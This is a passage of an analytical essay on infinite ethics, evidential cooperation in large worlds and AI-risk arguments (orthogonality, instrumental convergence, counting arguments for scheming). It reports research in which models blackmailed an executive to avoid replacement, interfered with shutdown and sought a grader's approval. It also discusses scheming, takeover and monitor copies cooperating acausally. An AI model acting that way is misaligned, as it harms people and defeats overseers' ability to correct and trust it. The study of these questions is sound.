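| +2, −1, +2, −1, … | Rises without limit | Infinitely good |
| +2, −1, −1, +2, −1, −1, … | Cycles through 2, 1 and 0 | None |
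| +2, −1, −1, −1, +2, −1, −1, −1, … | Falls without limit | Infinitely bad |

The order in which we add up gains and losses can change the total, even though the people and their gains and losses stay the same. Mathematicians treat the order as part of the problem, but people don't come in a natural order. Days do, so we could try adding up value day by day. But Carlsmith imagines an infinite line of immortal people who all start out happy. On the first day the first person becomes miserable forever, on the second day the second person does, and so on. On any given day, only finitely many people are miserable and infinitely many are happy, so the world looks wonderful if we count by days. But every person will have finitely many happy days followed by an eternity of misery, so it looks terrible if we count by lives.

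Even very weak principles can conflict. Suppose there is one person for each whole number, positive and negative, whose welfare equals that number. Giving everyone one more unit is better for every person, so it should be an improvement. But the new world still has exactly one person at each whole number, so the two worlds are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life. Carlsmith would give up this last principle, though he admits that it is hard to abandon.

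Some theories add up the value inside a sphere and then let the sphere grow to cover the universe. These theories can rank more outcomes, but their rankings depend on how close together people are. On such a view, moving infinitely many happy planets an inch closer together could be worth any finite amount of suffering.

Expected value breaks down too. If p is the probability that an act brings about an infinite good, and v is the value of what happens otherwise, then for any p above zero

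EV = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × v = ∞

If heaven has infinite value, a one in a trillion chance of it has the same expected value as a certainty of it. If there is also some chance of an infinite harm, the expected value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Nearly every grant a funder makes has some minuscule chance of each, so expected value can't rank the grants. Maximising the probability of an infinite good instead would mean sacrificing any finite benefit for the slightest increase in that probability, perhaps by converting people to whichever religion seems most likely to offer an eternal reward.

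### What this does to utilitarianism and longtermism

Carlsmith concludes that infinities rule out a simple utilitarianism that can be applied to every question. A utilitarian friend once warned Carlsmith, "I bite all the bullets", meaning that the friend would accept any conclusion that followed from maximising happiness, however unpleasant. Carlsmith argues that in infinite cases utilitarianism may not yield a conclusion to accept. To get one, the friend has to add rules about order, location or the boundaries between lives, which make the theory as complicated as its rivals.

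A utilitarian can restrict the theory to finite cases, but then needs a reason to ignore the infinite ones. The usual reason for accepting the unrestricted theory was that it needed no such exceptions.

Carlsmith argues that the finite version of longtermism faces a dilemma. If small chances of astronomical value outweigh the needs of the present, then by the same reasoning small chances of infinite value should outweigh astronomical value. The 10³⁸ lives in Bostrom's supercluster would then matter only as a means to infinite value. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why they accept the same reasoning when the value is astronomical but finite.

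The dilemma is a problem for anyone who relies on tiny probabilities. It is much less of a problem for someone who thinks that the risk from AI is 5% and that future people matter, because they can refuse every bet with odds worse than one in a million and still give the long-term future great weight. Carlsmith himself says we may be able to save some or all of longtermism's logic or its practical conclusions.

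Some theories designed for infinite worlds make people's location in space and time matter, whereas longtermists usually assume that it doesn't. But longtermists mainly need to reject caring less about people who live later, as Carlsmith notes, and that is very different from caring about how closely happy planets are packed together.

### The reply that value is finite

David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue that if our understanding of physics is roughly right, there is an upper limit to the value our decisions can affect, which is a reason to set the infinite cases aside. The effects of our actions can't travel faster than light, and a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information. The limit applies even if the universe is infinite, because we can't change most of it.

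Carlsmith agrees that known physics makes our causal influence finite, but replies that physics could be wrong, and that infinity multiplied by even a tiny probability is still infinite. Manheim counters that most past changes in physics have added limits, so a new theory is more likely to tighten the existing ones than to remove them. He also thinks that a nonzero probability isn't enough reason for people with limited time to study a possibility, because there are far too many such possibilities to examine, and the ones that attract attention may do so because they are interesting.

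For practical purposes Manheim has the better argument, but someone who gives even a one in 10²⁰ chance to the physics being wrong still has the infinite term in their calculation. To remove it, they must ignore that chance or put a limit on value, and both are forms of timidity. The physical limit by itself also does not prevent finite fanaticism, since Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives are well below it.

Manheim complains more broadly that infinite ethics takes up too much effort for a subject with so little bearing on real decisions. A critic could have said much the same in 2003 about *Astronomical Waste*, a short philosophy paper about settling other galaxies. Fifteen years later, a major foundation was planning to spend half its money on causes supported by similar arguments. But Bostrom's paper recommended reducing existential risk, which people could work on, while it is much harder to name a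 project that someone should start because of infinite ethics.

### Effects on AI research priorities

Carlsmith advises against projects aimed specifically at infinite outcomes for now. He recommends more research and, above all, wisdom longtermism, which would leave these problems to wiser descendants. Bostrom, Beckstead and Thomas have made similar suggestions. In practice this means reducing existential risk, including the risk from AI, which longtermists were already doing. Carlsmith remarks that this agreement with existing priorities may be suspiciously convenient. Because of it, even a funder fully persuaded by infinite ethics might keep the same grants.

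He does see one possible difference. Suppose we could either guarantee that our descendants settle one galaxy or take a 0.00001% chance that they settle a billion. The gamble has an expected value of 100 galaxies, so a simple utilitarian takes it. Someone who mainly wants a wise civilisation to exist so that it can work out what to do about infinities should probably choose the single galaxy. For AI, that would favour work on getting through the next few decades safely over work on how much of space our descendants eventually control. But most AI safety research is already aimed at the first.

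The clearest effect Carlsmith reports on anyone close to funding decisions is that infinite ethics was one of the topics that led Cotra to question whether longtermism should be effective altruism's only priority. That doubt was a reason to spread money across several worldviews, which could leave AI safety with a smaller share, but it didn't favour one AI problem over another. The subject's effect on philosophy is easier to see. At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute paid for Carlsmith's doctorate, and the Global Priorities Institute published working papers on fanaticism by Russell and by Beckstead and Thomas.

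## Acausal cooperation and the research it has led to

Bostrom thought that we might affect infinitely many people if the correct decision theory treats our choices as evidence of what distant people choose. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a sensible way to make decisions. If it is, we may have reason to help beings we can never meet. A few researchers have tried to work out what this would mean for AI design.

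### Playing against a copy of yourself

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. In Carlsmith's version, you and a perfect copy of yourself sit in rooms far apart, and each of you can either take $1,000 or send the other $1 million. You care only about your own money.

| What you get | Your copy sends $1 million | Your copy takes $1,000 |
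|---|---|---|
| You send $1 million | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose an act based on what it would cause. Nothing you do can affect your copy, and taking the $1,000 leaves you $1,000 better off whatever your copy does, so CDT favours taking it. Your copy reasons the same way, so you each get $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act you would be most glad to learn you had done. If you learned that you had sent the million, you would know that your copy had too, because it thinks exactly as you do. EDT therefore favours sending the money, and two players who follow it get $1 million each.

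The other player need not be a perfect copy. Let p be the probability that the other player sends the million if you do, and q the probability that they send it if you don't. EDT favours sending when

p × $1,000,000 > q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which means that p − q must be more than 0.001. Your choice only has to shift the probability of the other player's by more than 0.1 percentage points. If a stranger would send the money with a probability of 50.2% when you do and 50% when you don't, sending is worth $502,000 to you and taking is worth $501,000. The threshold is this low because the gift is worth a thousand times what it costs. If it were worth only twice as much, your choice would have to shift the probability by more than 50 points.

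Both theories give strange advice in some cases. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, describes a problem for CDT from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You choose between two bets on the claim that past events caused you to take the second bet. The first bet pays $10 if the claim is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second pays $1 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT favours the first bet because you can't change the past, and that bet is $9 better whether the claim is true or false. But if you take the first bet, the claim is false and you lose $1, whereas if you take the second, the claim is true and you win $1.

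In the standard problem for EDT, a medical condition causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking is harmless but is evidence of the condition, so EDT seems to advise against it. Defenders of EDT reply that a smoker already feels the urge to smoke, so giving in to it provides no further evidence of the condition. This reply doesn't obviously undermine cooperation with a copy, because the copy's choice depends on the same reasoning that you haven't finished yet.

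Many academic philosophers support CDT, and a significant minority support EDT. William MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone who doubts EDT may still have to act on it, because more is at stake if it is true. Their argument multiplies credence by stakes, as did the reasoning that worried Cotra at Open Philanthropy, and it needs a common scale for the two theories. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that the argument would be a kind of Pascal's mugging for someone almost certain of CDT, but denies that anyone should be that certain.

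### From one copy to a large universe

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) argues that we are in a position similar to playing against a copy of ourselves, because the universe probably contains many beings who make decisions as we do. The idea is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

Oesterheld starts from a game by the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter. Each can add either $2 to each other player's winnings or $5 to their own. If everyone is selfish, they get $5 each. If everyone is generous, they get 19 × $2 = $38 each. Hofstadter tells the players in the letter that he chose them because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

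A player who follows EDT should be generous if doing so raises the probability that each of the others is generous by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 2,000 players, the threshold would be about 0.13 percentage points. Weak correlations can therefore matter if there are enough other players, and a large universe could contain that many.

The argument for ECL needs these premises, in addition to EDT or something like it:

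1. The universe is so large that it contains many intelligent beings we can never reach.
2. Some of them make decisions similarly to us but have different values.
3. Their choices about whether to help others correlate with ours.
4. They care about what happens in our part of the universe, and we care about what happens in theirs.
5. We know enough about what they want to provide it at a reasonable cost.

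Someone who gave 80% credence to EDT, and to each of these premises given the ones before it, would be only 26% confident in all six. This calculation treats each one as either true or false, but several are matters of degree. A funder has to ask how strong the correlation is and how much we know.

Physics bears only on the first premise, which is probably the safest. Space may be infinite, and on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics there are many branches of reality. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL co-written by Chi Nguyen, argues that even people who doubt the universe is so large should give the possibility extra weight, because their choices would matter more if it were. People who reject fanaticism may not accept this argument, since it is another appeal to high stakes.

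Differences in values make cooperation worthwhile. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. They can do one more unit of good by their own standards, or 100 units for beings elsewhere who value happiness, art and science. Far away, an art lover lives among plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that would be easy to prevent. If the two reason alike, the first person's generosity is evidence that the second will be generous too, in which case each gives up one unit and gains 100.

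The agents don't have to be able to help each other directly. If A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A, all three gain when they all choose to help. A's generosity towards B is evidence that C will be generous towards A, even though B can't help A. Most cooperation on Earth depends on some prospect of getting something in return, but ECL depends on how many agents choose as we do, and selfish agents don't reduce that number.

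There would be some beings we could not help. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who care only about their own species and could not exist under our laws of physics. They may be excellent decision theorists, but nothing we do here matters to them. He also describes a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want only new theorems and will find most of them without us.

Cooperation also fails if it produces no gains. Suppose a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples each have 100 tons of steel. If the steel makes equally good paperclips and staples in both universes, neither monarch can do more for the other than for themselves.

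When there are gains, the condition for cooperating is simple. Suppose n agents all make the same choice. Each can create u units of good by their own standards, or v units for each of k agents picked at random from the group. If all of them help others, the chance that any one helper picks us is k/n, so we receive

n × (k/n) × v = kv

We should therefore cooperate when kv is greater than u, regardless of the size of the group, which cancels out. For example, if helping one random agent does twice as much good by that agent's standards as helping ourselves does by ours, we should help that agent. Oesterheld says the assumptions, including perfect correlation and identical choices, are unrealistic.

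### How much more we correlate with people like us

A selfish choice is also evidence about what other agents will do. It suggests that agents who share our values will be selfish too, which is good for those values. The case for ECL therefore depends on how strongly our choices correlate with those of agents who have other values, compared with those of agents who share ours.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* illustrates this with a million agents, of whom 10,000, including you, share your values. Each can spend $1 on their own values or have $3 divided equally among the values of all million agents. Your choice shifts the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.2 percentage points if they share your values, and by 0.1 points if they don't.

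| Source of expected money for your values | If you spend $1 on your values | If you share $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Your own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents who share your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

Sharing does better here, and almost all of the benefit comes from agents with other values. If the 0.1 points fell to 0.05, the total for sharing would fall to about $15 and selfishness would do better. The two break even at a little under 0.07 points, or roughly a third of the correlation with agents who share your values. Reducing both correlations by the same factor would hardly matter in a large enough population.

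The answer also depends on the gains from trade. Even if our correlation with agents who have other values were only a tenth as strong as with those who share ours, sharing would still be the better choice provided each agent could share about $10 instead of $3. Nobody has measured either correlation, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The introduction calls the ratio "highly contested" and takes no position on it, although Nguyen personally thinks it is high enough for ECL to matter.

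Acting on ECL can be very likely to influence some agents even if your chance of influencing each one is small. If you have an independent one in 1,000 chance of influencing each of a million agents, you will almost certainly influence about 1,000 of them. But if you have a one in 1,000 chance of influencing all of them and otherwise influence nobody, acting on ECL is a gamble on a small probability, much like the bets you should take if fanaticism is true.

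### What ECL would change about AI work

In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden looked for every practical consequence of ECL that seemed important. Finnveden calls the results speculative and isn't confident in any particular claim. They apply to people who would care mostly about distant worlds if their choices were evidence about enormous numbers of them.

Finnveden's largest estimate is that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times more valuable to build AI that would look for mutually beneficial deals even if it turned out to be misaligned. An AI that has escaped human control might meet alien civilisations in space, or bargain acausally with ones it never meets, and it could treat them well or badly. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden models when we should prefer giving one unit of good to a random distant civilisation over giving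 some smaller amount to our own values.

The multiplier applies to the value we would have placed on this work without ECL, so it doesn't show that the work is a good use of money. Finnveden says the multiplier depends on his intuition that we would care about aliens a little anyway. If a project of this kind was worth 1% as much as an equally expensive alignment project, ECL would raise that to between 1.5% and 10%.

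Finnveden doesn't think ECL much reduces the value of alignment work. A misaligned AI that took over would satisfy its own values, which distant AIs might share. If our choices correlated with those of distant AIs, we would have some reason to care about those values, which would make preventing a takeover less valuable. But the correlation is doubtful, because an AI's mind and circumstances probably differ from ours more than an alien's do. The AI might also not have values of the relevant kind. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave us reason to care about a random AI's values even half as much as our own, so alignment work should keep at least half of its value.

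He reaches a similar conclusion about other causes of extinction. If humans died out, aliens would eventually settle some of the space we would have used, and intelligence might evolve again on Earth. He roughly estimates that only 10% of that space would stay empty. If we cared about aliens' values as much as our own, preventing a deadly pandemic could lose up to nine-tenths of its value. If we cared half as much, it would lose less than half. Since the cases for preventing pandemics and an AI takeover both become slightly weaker, the balance between them may not change much.

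ECL might also change how people on Earth treat each other. Some longtermists mainly want to create flourishing futures, and others mainly want to prevent terrible suffering. Finnveden thinks each group should help the other when this takes little sacrifice, because helping is evidence that similar people elsewhere will do the same. He guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about what people with different values will do as about what people who share his values will do. If so, he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own.

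He would leave most questions about ECL to the future, when people should know more about what other civilisations value, but a few risks might need attention sooner. People or AI systems could make rash commitments, hoping to improve their bargaining position. They could also learn too much too soon. Once you have seen what another player did, your own choice is no longer evidence about it, so an agent that follows EDT can lose influence by gathering information. One possible precaution is to stop early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent.

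Other supporters have estimated ECL's importance in different units. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* quotes emails in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an angel who answers every question relevant to ECL would be worth 5% to 10% as much as one who answers every question relevant to alignment. He later thought that some of the figures behind this guess were too low. Oesterheld guesses that acting on ECL does as much for his values as multiplying his resources, and those of similar agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5.

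These guesses come from people who take ECL seriously, and none is based on data. Even Christiano's would leave alignment a much higher priority, but an idea 5% as valuable as alignment could still justify hiring a few people if almost nobody was working on it.

### Objections about whose choices match ours

Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, accepts ECL in theory but doubts that it should change anyone's priorities. He wrote the essay in 2023 and warns that it may not reflect his current views. He mainly argues that a correlation between two people's choices is fragile, because it requires them to accept similar decision theories, have similar evidence and process it in similar ways. A person may reach a different conclusion depending on their mood or who presents the argument.

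Suppose Alice plays one prisoner's dilemma against herself as she was before lunch, and another against a random stranger from another part of the universe who accepts the same decision theory. Her choice is surely better evidence about what her earlier self will do than about what the stranger will do. Buhler compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. If similar choices also tend to come from a shared origin, that origin has probably given the agents similar values. Our choices would then correlate mostly with those of agents who already want what we want, and we would have little to trade with them.

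Buhler has to show that correlation falls faster than the number of agents rises, and his lunch example doesn't settle that. ECL's supporters can agree that Alice correlates most strongly with near-copies of herself and still keep their view, because there may be vastly more agents who are only a little like her. In the example with a million agents, those with different values mattered more because there were 99 times as many of them, even though each correlation was half as strong.

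DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, addresses this point more directly, and Buhler considers this version of the case better than his own. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks the objection applies to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced ones. He later said that the argument "basically holds up", but that other topics matter more.

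Humans, aliens and AIs have very different options, so no single action is the generous one for all of them. One reply in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* is that they can still cooperate by making the same abstract choice. They could all consider whether to commit, from now on, to helping the agents they cooperate with, and their reasons for committing might be similar whatever their values. Supporters of this idea are optimistic that such a commitment is possible and natural enough for many agents to think of.

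A reader objected that people can't bind themselves so easily. Someone may sincerely intend to help a wide range of values and later face a concrete choice that requires a sacrifice. That later choice is evidence about other agents in the same situation, but it may not be evidence about who made the original commitment. Stronger ways to bind oneself, such as moving to a community with different values, are risky if the argument turns out to be wrong. The reader also thought that each such step makes a person's situation more unusual, which leaves fewer agents whose choices match theirs. This is a serious problem for humans, but an AI that could reliably commit to its future behaviour might solve it more easily.

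Even if our choices correlate with those of agents who have other values, we may not know what those agents want. Buhler argues that the agents we correlate with are unlikely to be typical of all agents who practise ECL, so evidence about the typical agent may mislead us. By relying on such evidence, Alice might neglect her own goals without helping the agents whose choices match hers. He doubts that she could learn more without running extremely detailed, resource-intensive simulations.

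Human values are easy to get wrong. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's example of a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, and so replays one perfect experience forever. He suspects that alien values are spread evenly enough that a slightly mistaken attempt to satisfy one civilisation's values would usually satisfy another's. If alien values were instead isolated from one another, such an attempt would help nobody.

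The usual answer to this ignorance is to choose actions that almost any agent would welcome. Most agents probably want more resources and would rather deal with a cooperative neighbour than a hostile one. This approach works fairly well for a general aim such as making AI cooperative, but it doesn't help with a narrower question, such as whether to spend money on art or on reducing suffering. Oesterheld accepts that we can't currently derive detailed policies from ECL.

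Cluelessness is a further worry, because our choices might be evidence about bizarre events that we can't assess. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that this would be true whether or not anyone acted on ECL. If our choices are evidence about distant agents, a grant to improve animal welfare has unknown acausal effects too. That is a fair answer to critics who single out ECL, but it is no reason to think that acting on ECL does more good than harm.

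Carlsmith, who takes EDT's answer to the twin case seriously, suspects that attempts to cooperate across the universe with our present understanding will later look badly misguided, even if the decision theory behind them is right. He compares our position to an early rung on Bostrom's ladder. His doubt is about acting now, so it is compatible with funding research on the subject.

### Other routes from distant agents to AI design

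The AI researcher Andrew Critch reaches a partly similar conclusion in *Acausal normalcy*. He argues that civilisations able to reason about one another at a distance would probably settle on norms that resemble ordinary decency, such as respecting boundaries. People who want AI to get along with distant agents should therefore mostly try to make it good in familiar ways, and needn't worry much about exotic threats or bargains. A reader who had reached similar conclusions through ECL asked who counts as a cooperation partner, since this affects which norms the group would share.

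Bostrom's paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) starts from the possibility that powerful agents already exist. They might be alien civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the simulators of our world or gods. Bostrom argues that if these agents share norms, we may have both moral and selfish reasons to build AI that respects those norms and to be somewhat humble about our own values.

This argument doesn't require EDT, because some of these agents might be able to affect us causally. It also challenges the usual aims of alignment more than Critch's advice does. His advice fits easily with building AI that serves people well, whereas Bostrom suggests that insisting on human norms at any cost could be a mistake. But nobody has observed the cosmic host, so a designer who wanted to follow its norms would have to guess them, much as a supporter of ECL has to guess what aliens value.

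### From ECL to a test of AI reasoning

Much of the early work came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering, and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. The center's *Overview* of the subject lists papers, posts and talks from 2017 and 2018, then none until 2023. The center now says that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is "not currently one of our research priorities". One of the 2023 works is Johannes Treutlein's 75-page *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He explains in it that he began the study on a summer fellowship in 2018 and didn't find time to finish it until 2023.

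The field has stayed very small. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* names only three groups known to have researched ECL: the Center on Long-Term Risk, an Open Philanthropy team, and a couple of people at a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory. The paper estimates that a newcomer could reach the research frontier with about three months of half-time study.

The clearest attempt to turn these ideas into AI safety work is a project by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen. They raised money for it on Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects, and planned to base part of the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They wanted to influence how AI systems reason about decision theory, especially to stop them from drifting towards CDT by accident. They thought an AI could lose all of humanity's resources by handling acausal interactions badly, or multiply the value humanity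 creates by handling them well.

They had already published a test of how well language models understand decision theory and which theories the models favour. They also proposed an experiment in which models play prisoner's dilemmas against themselves during training. This should teach the models to behave as causal decision theory recommends in those games, and the researchers would then check whether the training also changes the models' stated views on decision theory. Other plans included writing training data and persuading AI companies to use the results.

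Some of this research could be useful even if ECL is wrong. A chatbot talks to many people at once, so it could usefully consider what would happen if every copy of it gave the same advice. For example, if a million copies recommend the same quiet restaurant, it will get crowded. This reasoning doesn't depend on distant agents, because the copies act in one world and their effects add up in the ordinary way.

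The team argued that the work was urgent and that future people with AI assistants couldn't simply do it later. Training in which AI systems interact with each other often rewards behaviour that fits CDT, and companies may not notice. A system that follows CDT will also prefer successors that follow something close to it, so greater intelligence might not correct the mistake. Because most people know little about decision theory, the first AI systems they consult could shape what humanity comes to believe.

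This is a reasonable account of how an early mistake could last, but it doesn't show that one is likely. The team offered a longer document on why the work couldn't wait to individuals on request, so most readers of the proposal couldn't assess the full case. Finnveden prefers to leave most questions to a wiser future. That would support some of the project, such as preventing premature commitments, but it gives less reason to steer AI away from a particular theory.

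Thomas Larsen, who had a budget to give away through Manifund, supported the project after getting good references for the team. But he worried that it might make no progress, and that any progress was "sign uncertain", meaning it could do harm instead of good. One reason for concern appears in the proposal itself, which mentions that companies might train AI to follow CDT because this could make it easier to control. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, it doesn't want the two to cooperate without communicating, and better acausal reasoning might help them do that. The team thought companies could train particular systems to follow CDT without giving up the wider aim.

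The project had little funding. According to Nguyen's Manifund page, it received $80,050 through the site, almost all from two donations of $30,000 and two of $10,000. That is about 0.02% of Coefficient Giving's estimated spending on AI safety in 2025, though the team was also applying for money elsewhere. Larsen gave the rest of his budget after fewer people donated than he expected. He also noted that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, didn't fund this type of work.

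About six months after Manifund approved the project, the team reported that it had shifted its focus to the conceptual reasoning of language models, which means reasoning about questions with no available answer to check against, as in much of philosophy. It had built a dataset to measure this ability and was developing an AI critic that could write good objections to an argument. The team said that Anthropic had shown a lot of interest in the dataset.

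The researchers had not given up on acausal cooperation, and had drafted 10 to 15 posts explaining the field. They expected much of the future work on it to involve AI assistants, so they wanted assistants that could reason well about philosophical questions as early as possible. In a discussion below *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen had also admitted to not being excited about the existing ideas for making AI practise ECL. Nguyen agreed with much of another participant's suggestion to make AI philosophically competent and let it work out decision theory before it makes any important decisions.

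ECL therefore changed what a few people worked on, but the work it led to can be justified on much broader grounds. A funder who thinks EDT is false, or that we correlate only with people who share our values, could still want to know whether an AI can spot a bad argument. That funder would have less reason to pay for training data meant to steer AI away from CDT.

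## The arguments that founded AI safety and how they fared

Like the case for ECL, the case for AI safety began as pure argument. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky first argued that advanced AI would be dangerous, no system could plan or use a computer well enough for anyone to test the claim. Such systems now exist, so researchers can compare some of the founding arguments with how trained models behave.

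Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the traditional argument for AI existential risk in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. On this argument, people will struggle to specify what they want from an AI, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Whatever goal the AI ends up with, it will find it useful to survive and gain resources. If it also becomes far more intelligent than we are, it will successfully resist our attempts to correct it. The paper adds that critics have mostly responded in interviews and opinion pieces rather than in academic journals.

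This reasoning relies on two older claims, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. A later claim, the counting argument, is about which goals training is likely to produce. Ordinary training sometimes produces the predicted behaviour for the predicted reason, which confirms the prediction. More often the evidence is weaker, because a model's behaviour resembles the prediction but may have a more ordinary explanation, or appears only in a scenario that researchers built to provoke it.

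### Orthogonality

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like directions at right angles. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A chess program still aims to win as it gets better at chess, and by the same reasoning a machine could be more intelligent than humans and have making paperclips as its only final goal.

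Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal. The thesis also concerns only what is possible. It is a reply to the view that any system intelligent enough to be dangerous would also have the wisdom to be good. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values.

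The best objection is that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the fear of losing control assumes general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, while orthogonality is plausible only for a narrower skill at choosing means. If they are right, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow.

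I don't think this objection removes the danger. A system that is better than us at strategy, science and persuasion could defeat us without wondering whether paperclips matter, and a system that did wonder might judge the question by the values it already had. But the objection does show how little orthogonality establishes. Designers need to know which goals training will produce, and they can't learn that from a claim about what is possible.

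One example, even an artificial one, is enough to show that something is possible. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please different parties: the user, the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's work), and OpenAI's leadership. The copies started with the same abilities, but on short programming tasks each favoured the party it had learned to please.

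However, changing a model's loyalties was harder than the image of two independent directions suggests. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that the original model already leaned that way, and they suspect that more varied training would have fixed the problem. Loyalty in programming tasks is also much more limited than a final goal that an agent pursues for years.

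Outside such constructed cases, a language model's values depend heavily on its training data. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through its later training. Values related to safety grew stronger while the model learned to imitate example answers, then weakened when it learned from comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers could predict the changes in that last stage from the data alone, before any training, with a rank correlation of 0.741 (1 would mean a perfectly predicted order). These results are compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but we can learn far more about what a model will value from its data than from the thesis.

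### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. For example, an AI can't make paperclips, cure cancer or win at chess if it is switched off, so each of these goals gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. The usual list also includes gaining resources, reasoning better, and protecting the final goal from change, since an AI whose goal changes will stop working towards the original one.

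A small model shows where the force of the argument comes from. Suppose a machine can accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among k others. If we assign every outcome a value at random, the best one is equally likely to be any of them, so staying on is the better choice for a share of possible goals equal to

k / (k + 1)

If shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on leaves nine others available, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one a machine's goal ranks highest, then staying on is best for 90% of goals, and with 999 outcomes available instead of nine, it is best for 99.9%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems of this kind in 2021. The argument doesn't assume that the machine fears death or wants power for its own sake.

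The calculation assumes that the goal is drawn at random and that the machine pursues it perfectly, but training does neither. If developers reward a model for finishing a task and then stopping, its goals won't be a random sample, and most of them may rank shutdown first. The argument is also strongest for goals about the state of the world over a long period. A system whose only goal is to answer the current question honestly has little use for more computing power.

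The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that the argument is weaker than it looks even if goals are random. Agents with random desires would tend to leave less to chance, to preserve their desires and to prefer choices that keep more options open. Gallow found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these three tendencies only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

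If instrumental convergence is a good guide to real systems, we should expect capable agents to protect themselves even if nobody trained them to. The best-known test is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025. Models from several companies each handled email for a fictional firm and learned that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

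That seems to fit Omohundro's argument, but the scenario left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, call the scenario "highly contrived", and their work at Google DeepMind suggests another explanation. They studied a version of Gemini that had learned only by imitating example answers, many of them written by a teacher model. It blackmailed people in the test where other models did not.

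The blackmail came mainly from the teacher. For some small sets of training prompts, having a different teacher write the answers got rid of the blackmail, while deleting the prompts did not. The choice of teacher would be unlikely to matter so much if the model had worked out for itself that it had to survive to reach its goal. The blackmail looks more like a habit the model picked up from the teacher. The experiment doesn't settle whether reasoning about survival played any part in how the teacher acquired that habit.

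Tests in which models interfere with their own shutdown have a similar weakness, because the results depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. So the evidence for instrumental convergence comes mainly from constructed tests, and some of it has a simpler explanation. This doesn't refute the argument, which concerns agents that pursue the same aim for a long time, whereas most models today work on one task and then stop.

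### The counting argument

Language models learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader normally scores only what the model does, so several different goals could produce the same good behaviour and earn the same score.

A model might behave well because it wants what its developers want, because it cares only about high scores, or because it has some other long-term goal and behaves well for now so that nobody changes it. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls the third kind of model a schemer. The intended goal is fairly specific, but if instrumental convergence is right, almost any other long-term goal would give a model this reason to behave well. Far more goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so other things being equal, we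 should expect training to produce a schemer. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had developed an earlier version of this argument.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything general. Suppose a network has to sort 1,024 possible inputs into two groups, and it trains on 1,000 of them. It could treat the other 24 in

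2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million

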